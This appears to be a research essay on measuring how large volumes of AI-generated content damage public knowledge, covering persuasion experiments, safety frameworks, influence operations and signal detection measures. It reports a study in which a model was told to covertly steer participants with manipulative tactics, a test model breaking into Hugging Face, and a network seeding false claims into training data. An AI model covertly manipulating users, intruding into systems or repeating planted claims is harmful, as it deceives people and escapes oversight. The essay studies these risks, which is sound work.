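# Measuring the harm that large volumes of AI-generated content do to public knowledge

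## What persuasion tests measure and what they leave out

Generative AI models produce text, images, audio and video far more cheaply than people can, and their output now appears in search results, social media feeds, product reviews and news sites. Research on how this affects public knowledge has concentrated on persuasion. In a typical experiment, a participant reads a model's message or talks with the model, and researchers record whether the participant's opinion changes. But a large volume of generated content could also harm public knowledge without persuading anyone.

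Suppose a town council correctly warns that the tap water is contaminated. Within a day, several hundred AI-generated posts appear. Some deny the warning, some repeat it with the wrong dates, and some blame it on a company that sells filters. A resident reads twenty of them, believes none, concludes that nobody knows what is going on, and drinks the water. Testing whether any one of those posts persuaded people would not detect this harm, because none of them did.

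*Per-message persuasiveness* is the average change in a belief or choice that one message or conversation causes, compared with a control group. In the example, it is zero for every post. *Aggregate epistemic harm* is the damage that a body of content as a whole does to a population's ability to form accurate beliefs. The resident suffered this harm through the *information environment*, which consists of all the sources and channels through which a population learns about the world, from newspapers and official notices to search engines, chatbots and neighbours.

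AI companies mostly study persuasion as part of dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something that would help to cause serious harm. Companies usually run these tests before release, so that a bad result can lead them to add safeguards or hold the model back. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out the capabilities the company tracks and how it responds to the results, gives the example of testing whether a model can troubleshoot the laboratory steps involved in making a biological weapon. Testers can grade the answers without harming anyone. Persuasion is harder to test because the outcome is a change in another person's mind, so a direct test needs human participants.

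It also needs a control group, since people shift their opinions for all sorts of reasons. Researchers assign participants at random either to receive a treatment (here, a conversation with the model) or not to. The treatment effect is then a subtraction:

*treatment effect = average outcome with the treatment − average outcome without it*

If support for a policy averages 58 out of 100 among people who talked with the model and 53 among people who did not, the effect is 5 points. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything else, so a difference too large for chance must come from the treatment, here the conversation. The comparison works only if the treatment does not reach the control group. Content in general circulation reaches nearly everyone, so both groups have absorbed it before the experiment begins, and subtracting one average from the other removes its effect.

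### Google DeepMind's manipulation study

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people. Its nine experiments covered public policy, finance and health in each of the UK, the US and India. The paper defines persuasion as any influence on what a person believes or does. Rational persuasion offers facts and reasons that the person can examine. Manipulation gets around the person's reasoning, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information.

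Each participant first rated a belief from 0 to 100: support for a policy, the split of a sum of money between a safe fund and a risky one, or a preference between two food supplements. About a third of participants then turned over static cards, and the rest chatted with the model for at least five turns each way. The model's covert goal was to move the participant towards one side. For half of the chat group, the researchers also instructed it to use specific manipulative tactics ("explicit steering"). For the other half, they gave it only the goal and told it not to invent misinformation or deceive ("non-explicit steering"). The cards were one-sided too, so the study compares a slanted conversation with slanted reading matter rather than with no persuasion at all.

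Participants then gave a second rating and were asked to act on it in two ways. In the policy experiments, they could sign a petition and donate part of a bonus payment ($3 in the US) to a campaign group. In the finance experiments, they could ask to see a professional adviser and stake extra bonus money on their chosen portfolio. In the health experiments, they could ask for a health adviser and give up bonus money for a trial of the supplement. At the end, the researchers disclosed that the campaign groups, funds and supplements were all fictitious.

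The researchers turned the ratings into yes-or-no outcomes. They counted people who began on the opposite side from the model or cards as "flipped" if their second rating crossed the midpoint. They counted people who began neutral or in agreement as "strengthened" if they moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale, so a person who started at 60 had to reach 80.

They report the results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the number of people who experience it divided by the number who do not. In finance, 153 people in the card group flipped and 282 did not, so the odds were 0.54. Under explicit steering, 327 flipped and 175 did not, so the odds were 1.87. Dividing the second figure by the first gives an odds ratio of 3.44. 35% of the card group flipped, compared with 65% of those who talked with the steered model. A ratio of 1 means no difference from the cards,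 and an asterisk below marks a ratio whose 95% confidence interval excludes 1.

| Outcome | Steering | Public policy | Finance | Health |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Belief strengthened | Explicit | 1.46* | 4.76* | 1.04 |
| | Non-explicit | 1.39* | 3.53* | 0.73* |
| Belief flipped | Explicit | 2.10* | 3.44* | 1.42* |
| | Non-explicit | 1.83* | 3.05* | 0.79 |
| Signed petition or asked for adviser | Explicit | 1.34* | 1.20 | 1.07 |
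| | Non-explicit | 1.25* | 1.16 | 1.05 |
| Committed money | Explicit | 1.25 | 1.52* | 1.16 |
| | Non-explicit | 1.25 | 1.38* | 1.02 |

The model clearly changed people's beliefs about policy and finance, but it had less effect on their actions. In the policy experiments, about 40% of participants signed the petition after talking with the explicitly steered model, compared with 34% after reading the cards. The difference in donations (15% against 12%) could be due to chance. In finance, 62% staked their extra bonus, compared with 52% in the card group.

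The domains are harder to compare than the table suggests because their control groups differed. Only 17% of people in the finance card group strengthened their belief, compared with 47% in policy and 58% in health, and this low figure inflates the ratio for finance. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the health cards, which they presented as focus-group reviews, may have appealed to participants more than the analysts' views and search summaries on the other cards. Participants also found the model repetitive and less knowledgeable on health, possibly because of its built-in caution on medical topics. The health results are therefore weak evidence that people generally resist AI persuasion on health. Participants in India also differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons.

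The study also measured how often the model used manipulative tactics. A second language model checked every reply in the policy conversations for eight of them: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, blaming an out-group, casting doubt on the people and institutions around the user, casting doubt on the user's own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies under explicit steering and 8.8% under non-explicit steering. Despite this more than threefold difference, about 49% of opponents flipped under explicit steering and 46% under non-explicit steering, and the difference between the two was not significant on any of the four policy outcomes.

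Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less belief change, while blaming an out-group and casting doubt on a person's surroundings were associated with more. No tactic was significantly associated with what people did. These correlations within conversations are weak evidence of cause, because a model may well use appeals to fear when someone is already resisting. The judge was also right about 95% of the time on clear examples but only 57% of the time on a set of difficult ones. In finance and health, explicit steering outperformed non-explicit steering on some belief outcomes, but the judge did not score those conversations, so it is unknown whether the extra tactics were responsible. Still, the policy result shows that a developer cannot predict how many people a model will influence by counting manipulative phrases in its output.

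The study does not measure whether participants' beliefs became more accurate. The policy questions have no agreed right answer, and the funds and supplements are fictional. The closest it comes to measuring aggregate harm is in tracking how often the model cast doubt on a person's surroundings, which include the news media, and whether the participant changed position on the policy in question. The questionnaire afterwards covered participants' impressions of the chatbot, their skill with AI and their attitudes towards it, but not their trust in the news. The scores therefore would not show whether the experiment had made participants more suspicious of newspapers.

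Akbulut and colleagues studied conversations between one person and one model, which they say only partly addresses manipulation of groups or societies. They did not test AI as a tool for writing an influence campaign's material. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, Google DeepMind's announcement of the study, adds that behaviour in a controlled laboratory setting does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it. The researchers said they studied small harms partly because small harms to individuals might amount to a large one for society. They did not test whether this happens, and there is reason to doubt that the effects of single messages simply add up.

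### Facts as the main lever

Two large experiments from 2025 fit with the finding that manipulative tactics don't drive persuasion. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues) examined what makes a chatbot persuasive on political issues. According to Akbulut and colleagues' summary, the main factor was how many facts the model's replies contained, while model size and tailoring messages to the individual mattered less. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues) reports experiments in the US, Canada and Poland in which models persuaded voters by presenting relevant facts and evidence. Work by Hackenburg and colleagues also indicates that models can out-argue human persuaders, including political consultants. The evidence on tailoring is less settled, since Matz and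 colleagues reported in 2024 that messages matched to a reader's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive than generic ones.

If persuasion comes mostly from factual claims, a high persuasion score is ambiguous. A voter who changes sides after learning something true and relevant is better informed than before, but gets the same score as a voter won over by a false statistic. Persuasion can therefore be large without any epistemic harm, and the water example shows that real harm can occur without persuasion. This makes persuasion scores a weak proxy for aggregate epistemic harm, even when they measure persuasion well.

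### Which capabilities companies choose to track

Companies disagree about whether to count persuasion as a dangerous capability. Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025 and gave it its own "critical capability level". The company's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* defines such a level as the point at which a model, without mitigations, may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), from October 2026, still treats harmful manipulation as a misuse risk, alongside cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The report spends about eleven pages assessing the model against the critical level and has a section on independent external testing, but its chapter on safeguards against misuse has headings only for cybersecurity and the weapons risks. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model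 Card* (2026) also lists harmful manipulation among the dual-use capabilities that the company assesses.

Even so, the category is narrow. King describes Google DeepMind's manipulation level as covering models that people could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behaviour "in direct human-AI interactions". A model that writes ten thousand posts for someone else to publish does not interact directly with the people who read them.

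OpenAI, by contrast, dropped persuasion from its framework in April 2025. The beta version had tracked it as one of four risk categories, alongside cybersecurity, weapons threats and model autonomy. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that the company would instead handle persuasion through its Model Spec (the rules for how its models should behave), limits on the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse, including influence operations. To remain in the framework, a capability now had to create a risk that met five criteria. OpenAI stated that persuasion risks did not fit these criteria but did not specify which ones they failed. The right-hand column below is therefore an inference from the wording of the criteria, and it concerns a slow, diffuse harm to public knowledge rather than persuasion in general.

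| Criterion | What OpenAI requires | Would a slow, diffuse harm meet it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plausible | An identifiable causal path from frontier AI to a severe harm | Arguably, by a long path |
| Measurable | Capability evaluations that closely track the potential for that harm | Not at present |
| Severe | A plausible scenario that reaches the bar for severe harm | Only as a sum of small losses or through later events |
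| Net new | An outcome that nobody could achieve at that scale or cost with, for example, the tools of 2021 | Open to dispute |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel at once, or that no feasible measure can repair | Not instantaneous; possibly irremediable |

A gradual loss of trust or skill most clearly fails the requirement on timing. Because it isn't instantaneous, it would qualify only if nobody could repair it. Whether anyone could is an open question, but OpenAI's support for content provenance (technical records of where an image or text came from) suggests that the company thinks remedies exist.

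Measurability is nearly as serious an obstacle. A capability evaluation tests a model, but how confused a population becomes depends on how much content operators publish, which platforms carry it and how readers respond. A cheap, mediocre model might add as much confusion as the best one available. This also complicates the "net new" criterion. AI-generated propaganda and spam could meet it, even though both long predate 2021, because OpenAI's wording covers scale and cost, which AI generation changes. But it is hard to show that *frontier* models make the difference when older ones already write passable posts.

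OpenAI's severity threshold is thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Lost knowledge is not measured directly in these terms. It could still meet the threshold by contributing to a later event, such as an epidemic in which people ignore sound advice. Small losses could also add up to the threshold. If a billion people each lost 200 dollars' worth of time sorting good information from bad, the total would be 200 billion dollars. But no one would see such a loss happen, and attributing it to a particular model would be close to impossible.

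OpenAI argues for moving persuasion elsewhere because many of its risks need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". For aggregate harm this is a fairly strong argument, since holding back one company's model would not stop other models from producing large volumes of content. But the argument is about remedies and leaves open who will measure the harm. The same framework has "research categories" for capabilities that fail the criteria but might still contribute to severe harm, and OpenAI commits to developing better threat models and measurements for them. It put nuclear and radiological risks in that group, but not persuasion.

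Fortune (2025) reported that some outside experts praised the clearer risk categories, while others raised concerns about the changes. The commentary *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* singled out the removal of persuasion as unacceptable. In discussing autonomous AI, it also rejected as "doomed" the general policy of defending only against threats that one can describe in detail. That objection also applies to diffuse harms, which are hard to describe that way. But a framework for release decisions needs a threshold that a company can test against, and the objection does not provide one.

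In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) promised to "evolve" the framework, for reasons unrelated to persuasion. One of OpenAI's unreleased models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during testing, and there was early evidence that its Astra model might reach the critical threshold for cyberattacks. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, described the change as a rewrite. The announced changes concern monitoring, alignment and security during training and deployment, and OpenAI did not mention persuasion. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from 1 September 2026, still applied the framework and linked to the April 2025 announcement. Four weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described another framework, still in progress, for documenting the safety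 of training runs.

### Harms that persuasion tests do not register

A model could pass every test described above while content from it and from others caused any of the following:

- People may become worse at separating true claims from false ones, even if no particular falsehood convinces them.
- Doubt may spread to true reports, which also helps anyone who wants to dismiss genuine evidence as fake.
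- Readers may give up checking, because finding out whether an item is reliable takes more time and effort than they can spare.
- Editors, moderators, peer reviewers and others who check information on the public's behalf may receive more than they can examine.
- Many posts from a single operator may pass for the independent agreement of many people.
- Publishers of reliable information may lose readers and income if the public cannot tell their work from cheap imitations.

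## Why the harm of many messages is not the sum of their effects

The simplest way to estimate what a body of content does to a population is to multiply what each message does by how often people see it:

*total effect = effect per exposure × number of exposures*

*Exposure* is the number of times people see an item, which can be very different from the number of items someone produces. Suppose a city has one million residents, and their support for a policy is measured on a 100-point scale. One message moves each reader by 4 points but reaches only 10,000 people, so it moves the city's average by 0.04 points. Another moves each reader by only 0.1 points, too little for most experiments to detect, but reaches 800,000 people, so it moves the average by 0.08 points. The second message has twice the effect on the city, even though the first would score forty times higher on a persuasion test.

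### Vaccine headlines on Facebook

In 2024 Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand published a study in *Science* that applied this multiplication to real data. They wanted to know how strongly content on Facebook had discouraged Americans from getting the COVID-19 vaccine. MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) describes their method.

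*Quantifying the Impact of Misinformation and Vaccine-Skeptical Content on Facebook* (Allen, 2025) first measured persuasion. In randomised experiments with 18,725 participants in total, the researchers showed people the headlines of 130 vaccine-related stories and measured the change in their intention to get vaccinated. A separate group rated the same headlines for qualities such as plausibility and political leaning. One quality reliably predicted the effect: how strongly a headline suggested that the vaccine was bad for a person's health. The researchers then used crowd ratings and language-processing software to extend their predictions beyond the tested headlines, to all 13,206 vaccine-related links that were widely viewed on Facebook in the first three months of 2021. They combined each prediction with Facebook's data on how many users had seen the link. The resulting estimates cover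 about 233 million US users.

Facebook links that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation did more damage per view than other vaccine content. But they received only 8.7 million of the 2.7 billion views, or 0.3%, as CIDRAP reported in *Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance*. Averaged over all users, flagged links lowered the intention to vaccinate by 0.05 percentage points. Unflagged links that cast doubt on the vaccine lowered it by 2.28 points, about 46 times as much. Many of these were accurate stories from respected news outlets. The most-viewed link was a *Chicago Tribune* story about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after his vaccination. It drew 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged links together. The article acknowledged that the cause of death was uncertain, but the headline suggested otherwise.

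There was about one view of a flagged headline for every 27 users, so an average loss of 0.05 points per user works out to roughly 1.3 points per view. That is a sizeable effect for one headline, but the average loss was small because so few users saw one.

The absolute numbers are less certain than the comparison. People in a survey read the headline in front of them, while people on Facebook may scroll past it, so the experiments could overstate both effects. Correcting for this would shrink both figures but leave their ratio unchanged. The experiments also measured whether people intended to get vaccinated, not whether they did. A loss of 2.28 percentage points across 233 million users is equivalent to about 5.3 million people changing their minds, but the paper's exploratory estimate is that up to 3 million more Americans might have been vaccinated without this content. The data also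 covered only links, so they leave out whatever people wrote or filmed themselves.

None of this content needed AI, but the study shows that counting false items can give a badly wrong estimate of harm. Most of the estimated damage came from true stories with slanted headlines in places where tens of millions of people would see them. A developer who tested whether a model would write false claims about vaccines would miss this kind of content.

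### Where the multiplication fails

The average Facebook user in the study saw vaccine-related links about twelve times in three months. Weighting each link's effect by its views simplifies the calculation, but it assumes that the tenth worrying headline has as much effect as the first, which is probably wrong.

The formula gives the same result whether one person sees a claim ten times or ten people see it once. But repetition by itself makes a claim more believable, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino reported it in 1977, after asking students to rate the truth of plausible trivia statements in three sessions, two weeks apart. Ratings rose for the statements that were repeated in every session and stayed flat for the new ones. The usual explanation is that familiar statements are easier to take in, and people treat that ease as a sign of truth.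 Pennycook, Cannon and Rand found in 2018 that a single earlier viewing had the same effect on false news headlines, though not on absurd claims such as that the earth is a perfect square. So a post that has no effect in a test with a single viewing might still have one the third time someone sees it. An operator can also use AI to reword the claim each time, which makes the repetition harder to spot.

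The gains from repetition shrink, however. When Hassan and Barber (2021) showed people trivia statements up to 27 times, the second encounter raised belief the most and later ones added less and less. Suppose the first exposure to a claim moves a reader by 2 points and each further one has half the effect of the one before. Twenty exposures would then move the reader by just under 4 points in total, and so would two hundred. Multiplying the first exposure's effect by the number of exposures would instead give 40 points for twenty and 400 for two hundred, which is more than a 100-point scale allows.

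An evaluator therefore needs the *dose-response curve*, the relation between the amount of generated content in an environment and the size of an effect. The curve for belief in a trivia statement rises fast and then flattens, but there is no good reason to assume that other harms follow the same shape. One odd post about the tap water might not bother a resident, while twenty might make her give up on finding out what is true. That curve would stay flat at first and then climb, so an experiment with a single message would measure only the flat part.

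Messages can also cancel each other out. If everyone in a city reads one post that moves them 2 points up and another that moves them 2 points down, the average opinion doesn't change. The formula handles this correctly if the effects have plus and minus signs, but an average change of zero can hide confusion like that caused by the tap-water posts. Because messages can cancel out, the effect of each one depends on which others people see. A post that moves people by 2 points in a laboratory, where nobody answers it, may move them much less in an election where the other side has the same tools.

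People have limited time to read each day, so a new post also displaces something else they would have read. Its effect is what it does to the reader minus what the displaced item would have done. If a harmless post displaces an accurate warning about drinking water, the reader is worse off. A false post that displaces a similar false post does the reader no additional harm.

Finally, content can affect people it did not reach and claims it did not mention. For example, a reader who comes to doubt the water company tells her neighbours, who never saw the post. These effects are called *spillover*, and multiplying the effect of one exposure by the number of exposures leaves them out.

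### When one person's exposure changes another's outcome

Repetition, diminishing returns and opposing messages make it harder to add up the effects of many messages, but an ordinary experiment can still account for them. Researchers can assign some people to see a claim once and others to see it twenty times, with or without a rebuttal, and compare the averages. This comparison assumes that one person's outcome does not depend on which treatment another person receives, which statisticians call *no interference*. Displacement and social influence are a more serious problem because they can violate that assumption.

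Suppose that 500 of a town's 1,000 residents see a set of posts and become 5 points more suspicious of the water company. They then talk to the other 500, who become 3 points more suspicious. If researchers use the second group as a control, they will measure an effect of 2 points per person, or 1,000 points across the 500 people who saw the posts. The true total is 4,000 points (500 × 5 plus 500 × 3), because nobody would have become more suspicious without the posts. The estimate is a quarter of the true total because the posts also affected the control group, through conversation.

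If a post displaces another in only one person's feed, the experiment will measure what that person loses. But ranking software connects people's feeds, so displacement can also cause interference. If the posts attract clicks from the treated residents, the ranking system may respond by moving the council's warning further down in everyone's feed. Both groups then know less about the water than they otherwise would, by about the same amount, so the measured difference between them is close to zero. Simulations can model how displacement spreads through a network, and experiments that randomise whole towns or communities can measure much of the spillover that randomising individuals misses.

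Because of diminishing returns and opposing messages, the simple product usually overstates persuasion, but spillover can make it far too small. The product is therefore not a safe upper or lower limit on the harm.

### The argument that demand limits the harm

A different line of criticism accepts the formula and questions whether AI changes anything in it. The number of exposures is itself a product:

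*number of exposures = number of items × average exposures per item*

If people's attention is fixed, producing a hundred times as many items cuts the average audience of each to a hundredth. Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, make the fullest case for this view. They argue that more supply leads to more consumption only if misinformation was scarce or people wanted more than they could find, and they see no evidence of either. False stories were already cheap to make and free to read, while good journalism is often behind a paywall, yet the average internet user consumes very little misinformation. Most of it is consumed by a small group of very active people, who tend to be strong partisans or to distrust institutions. Because these people care more about the general narrative than about any particular story, the existing stories are enough for them. Conspiracy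 theories are similarly available across the world but more popular in more corrupt countries, which also suggests that consumption depends on demand.

The same reasoning applies to better fakes, which most people would not see because they get their news from a handful of mainstream outlets. Journalists can also use generative AI. Simon, Altay and Mercier draw on earlier work by Acerbi, Altay and Mercier to estimate that AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times more than that of reliable content to tip the balance, because reliable content is so much more common. Generative AI also does little to reduce the main expense of targeting particular individuals, which is reaching them. In *Generative AI and elections*, a later piece, Simon and Altay still judged the fears overblown on the available evidence.

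The point about attention is hard to dispute, since a post can't persuade people who never see it. But false posts, though plentiful on average, can be scarce in particular places. When a town's water becomes contaminated, no false posts about it exist yet, and there may be only one or two reliable notices. The same could be true of local elections and of languages with few news outlets. Simon, Altay and Mercier say that their evidence comes mostly from wealthy democracies with competitive media, and that they cannot rule out larger harm elsewhere.

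The Facebook study also poses a problem for their case. It confirms that flagged misinformation was rare and that its impact depended on exposure, but it found a large estimated effect from content that is neither false nor rare. If "misinformation" covers only falsehoods, people who seldom see it may still be poorly informed.

### The Russian operation on Twitter in 2016

The Internet Research Agency, an organisation with close links to the Russian government, ran accounts that posed as ordinary Americans during the 2016 presidential campaign. In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) studied 1,496 Americans who had answered surveys before and during the campaign and had shared their Twitter account names. The researchers collected some 1.2 billion posts from the accounts these people followed and searched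 for posts from accounts that Twitter had identified as Russian.

The researchers estimate that 32 million American users could have seen at least one of the Russian operation's posts, but 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposures, and 10% accounted for 98%. For ordinary news media, the top 1% accounted for 24%. In the last month of the campaign, respondents had an average of about 4 Russian posts a day in their timelines (the median was 0), alongside 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. The people who received the most Russian posts were strong Republicans, who were already very likely to vote for Donald Trump.

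Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in people's positions on eight political issues, in how far apart they thought the candidates were, or in their voting. Their model's estimate of the change in the vote for Trump was −0.18 percentage points, with a 90% interval from −1.15 to 0.78.

This fits the demand argument well, but the null result is less precise than it sounds. One per cent of the sample is about 15 people, so the study provides little evidence about the effects of heavy exposure. For nearly all of the opinion measures, the researchers could rule out relationships larger than 0.2 standard deviations, but not the small effects typical of political advertising; one experiment they cite found an effect of about 0.01. Exposure was also not random, and the researchers could see which posts were in a timeline but not which ones people read.

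People also didn't seek this content out. They saw most of it through retweets by accounts they already followed, and by election day retweets made up 75–80% of exposure. A feed can therefore show material to people who have no interest in it, although in this case it mostly reached people who were already convinced.

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) interpret the same result differently in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*. Rand, who worked on the Facebook study, co-wrote the paper. They accept that the operation had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout, and attribute this partly to its reliance on human workers, who cost money, post slowly and can test only a limited number of variations. They expect groups of AI agents with lasting identities to overcome these limits by joining communities, watching what gets a response and adapting. They describe their claims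 about the resulting harms as conditional. If they are right, the 2016 figures reflect a limit that AI may remove. But they would need to show that such agents attract real audiences, since people don't have more time to read when posts are produced faster.

They also point out that the operation aimed to spread uncertainty and distrust, which the surveys did not measure. Eady and colleagues raise the related possibility that the campaign had its largest effect by convincing Americans that it had worked, and so damaged faith in the election. That effect would spill over through news coverage to people who never had a Russian post in their timeline.

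### AI music on Deezer

Music is not public information, but the streaming service Deezer has measured both how much AI-generated material arrives and how much of it people play, which few news platforms report. Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, and on peak days they make up more than half of all new music (Wendel, 2026, *AI music toggle lets users filter content*). They account for only 1–3% of streams. Even that share overstates the human audience, because Deezer found that up to 85% of these tracks' streams in 2025 were fraudulent, meaning that someone had manipulated the play counts, which can earn royalties. At that rate, genuine listening to these tracks would be 0.15–0.45% of all streams.

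AI music's low share of listening on Deezer reflects the platform's decision as well as the public's taste. Deezer removes the AI tracks it detects from its recommendations and editorial playlists, more than 42 million of them between January 2025 and August 2026. Listeners probably didn't avoid AI music because they heard the difference, since 97% of people in a survey for Deezer failed a blind test with two AI songs and one real one. And if most AI uploads exist to collect fraudulent royalties, their makers had little reason to seek human listeners.

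Wendel (2026) reported in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* that nearly 57% of the more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other streaming services in October 2026 already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. In the accompanying survey, 74% of streaming users thought they had none. The two groups are different people, and one track in a playlist is not much exposure. Still, AI-generated music can reach more than half of a group of users while making up a tiny share of total listening. The share of listening is the better measure for persuasion, but the proportion of people reached may matter more for a harm that needs only occasional contact, such as doubt about whether anything is genuine.

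### The influence campaigns of October 2026

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (8 October 2026) describes two covert campaigns whose ChatGPT accounts the company had banned. One group worked from Russia and targeted Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. The other worked from Iran and wrote mostly about the US–Iran war.

The Iranian group's work comes closest to a side-by-side comparison. Its operators generated batches of social media comments in English and Persian, which drew few likes, views or replies. They also invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish long articles and pitch them to editors. According to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, about a dozen outlets published nearly 100 of the articles, including one outlet with almost 2 million Facebook followers. There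 were far fewer articles than comments, but the articles reached established audiences.

The Russian operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors and less often to make fake material. Yet one of their schemes became the widest-reaching influence operation OpenAI had come across, NPR reported in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). The operators said they posed as a regional education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet covered one event, a Polish news report followed, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament then suggested banning the entry of people who professed support for Bandera. The campaigns that placed stories in established media appeared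 to reach more people than those that relied on fake social media accounts.

This evidence supports the claim that reaching people is the bottleneck, but it also shows that how hard it is to reach people depends partly on how hard it is to write. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI had helped the Iranians produce language authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, which an operation like theirs would have struggled to do a few years earlier. If better writing gets a fake journalist past an editor, AI has increased the number of exposures without any rise in public demand for propaganda.

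Two campaigns are a small, biased sample. OpenAI can report only on the people it catches misusing its models. A network of fake accounts that worked well might look like ordinary users and never appear in such a report. The operators' own claims are also unreliable because they can overstate a campaign's effects. OpenAI found that the Russian operators took credit for events they had not caused.

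### Harms that finite attention does not prevent

The evidence from all three cases counts against the fear that ten times as many false posts will convince ten times as many people. Simon, Altay and Mercier are probably right that production has not been the main constraint on persuasion by content that people have to see and believe, at least in the countries they studied.

Their argument is much weaker where the harm grows with the number of items rather than with public demand for them. A journal editor or a platform moderator has to deal with submissions whether or not any reader wants them. Software that gathers text from the web also takes in material regardless of demand. Schroeder and colleagues point to a pro-Kremlin network called Pravda, which copies articles across hundreds of websites that few humans visit. Its main audience appears to be the programs that collect training data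 for language models. If a model learns the network's false claims and repeats them in its answers, they reach people who never visited the original sites.

The number of messages can also mislead people who read very few of them. Someone judging whether most of the town opposes a new reservoir may look at the number of comments and read only two. One operator with several hundred accounts can raise that number without anyone having to read much of what the accounts post. Schroeder and colleagues regard this kind of fabricated agreement as a central danger of AI agents working together.

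People who learn that convincing fakes exist can start to doubt genuine recordings without ever having seen a fake, so limiting exposure to fakes would not prevent this distrust. Simon, Altay and Mercier reply that politicians could already dismiss true evidence as fabricated, since the means to fabricate it are decades old. They argue that whether people believe such denials depends more on partisanship and prior trust in the speaker than on the technology. They also warn that exaggerated talk about AI could reduce trust in accurate news. AI-generated content, or at least its reputation, would then cause harm even if almost no one saw any of it.

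## Confusion: measuring whether people can still tell true from false

The resident in the tap-water example believed none of the false posts, but she could no longer tell that the council's warning was accurate. *Confusion* here means a loss of discernment, where people get worse at telling true claims from false ones, or a loss of certainty, where they can still tell them apart but are too unsure to act on their judgment. Asking people only whether they believe a particular falsehood will miss both, because a confused person may well say no. Researchers also have to ask about true claims and about how sure people are of their answers.

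### Signal detection theory

Suppose that researchers show people true and false headlines and ask whether each one is true. The *hit rate* (H) is the proportion of true headlines that people accept, and the *false-alarm rate* (F) is the proportion of false headlines they accept. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions based on imperfect evidence, turns these two rates into a measure of skill and a measure of bias.

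The theory assumes that each headline gives the reader an impression of how true it is. True headlines seem truer than false ones on average, but the impressions vary, so the two kinds form overlapping bell curves. The reader sets a cut-off and accepts every headline above it. Her answers depend on how far apart the curves are and where she puts the cut-off.

To recover these from H and F, researchers use the function z, which converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The formulas are:

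*discernment: d′ = z(H) − z(F)*

*response bias: c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2*

*Discernment*, or d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), is the distance between the two curves. It is 0 if people accept false headlines as often as true ones. *Response bias*, or c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the curves. A negative c means people lean towards answering "true" whatever the headline, and a positive c means they lean towards "false".

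Suppose the people of a city accept 80% of true headlines and 30% of false ones. Since z(0.8) is 0.842 and z(0.3) is −0.524, d′ is 1.37 and c is −0.16. The table shows two ways a flood of generated content could then affect these people.

| Population | True headlines accepted | False headlines accepted | d′ | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the flood | 80% | 30% | 1.37 | −0.16 |
| Confused | 70% | 40% | 0.78 | −0.14 |
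| Distrustful | 60% | 13.3% | 1.37 | 0.43 |

The confused population accepts more false headlines and rejects more true ones. The distrustful population can tell true from false as well as before, but it is more reluctant to accept any headline. It now accepts fewer than half as many false headlines as before and rejects twice as many true ones. A researcher who counted only false beliefs would miss the second change and conclude that the flood had helped this population.

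Counting correct answers is not a reliable alternative. Someone who believes everything can get the same score as someone who believes nothing, as Schemer, Tulin and Hameleers (2026) note in *Biased Judgment or Lack of Skill?*, a study of judgments about Russia's war against Ukraine. The score also depends on how many of the test's headlines are true. If half are true, the three populations get 75%, 65% and 73% right, so the confused one does worst. If 90% are true, they get 79%, 69% and 63% right, and the distrustful one does worst. d′ and c are the same in both tests.

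People may apply different standards to claims they like and claims they don't, so a single cut-off can be too simple. In *Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem*, Gawronski, Ng and colleagues (2026) therefore separate out a third quantity, "myside bias", the tendency to accept information that agrees with one's own views.

A drop in d′ could also mean either that false items have become more convincing or that readers have become less careful or less able. To isolate a change in readers, researchers have to test them on the same items before and after exposure to large volumes of AI-generated content, or give the same items to a group that was not exposed. Using new items drawn from current content would measure both changes together.

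### Confidence and "don't know" answers

A person's true-or-false answers can stay the same while her confidence falls sharply. If she was 90% sure that her council's warning to boil tap water was true and is now 55% sure, she will still answer "true", but she may no longer boil the water. Researchers can detect this change by asking for a probability with each answer.

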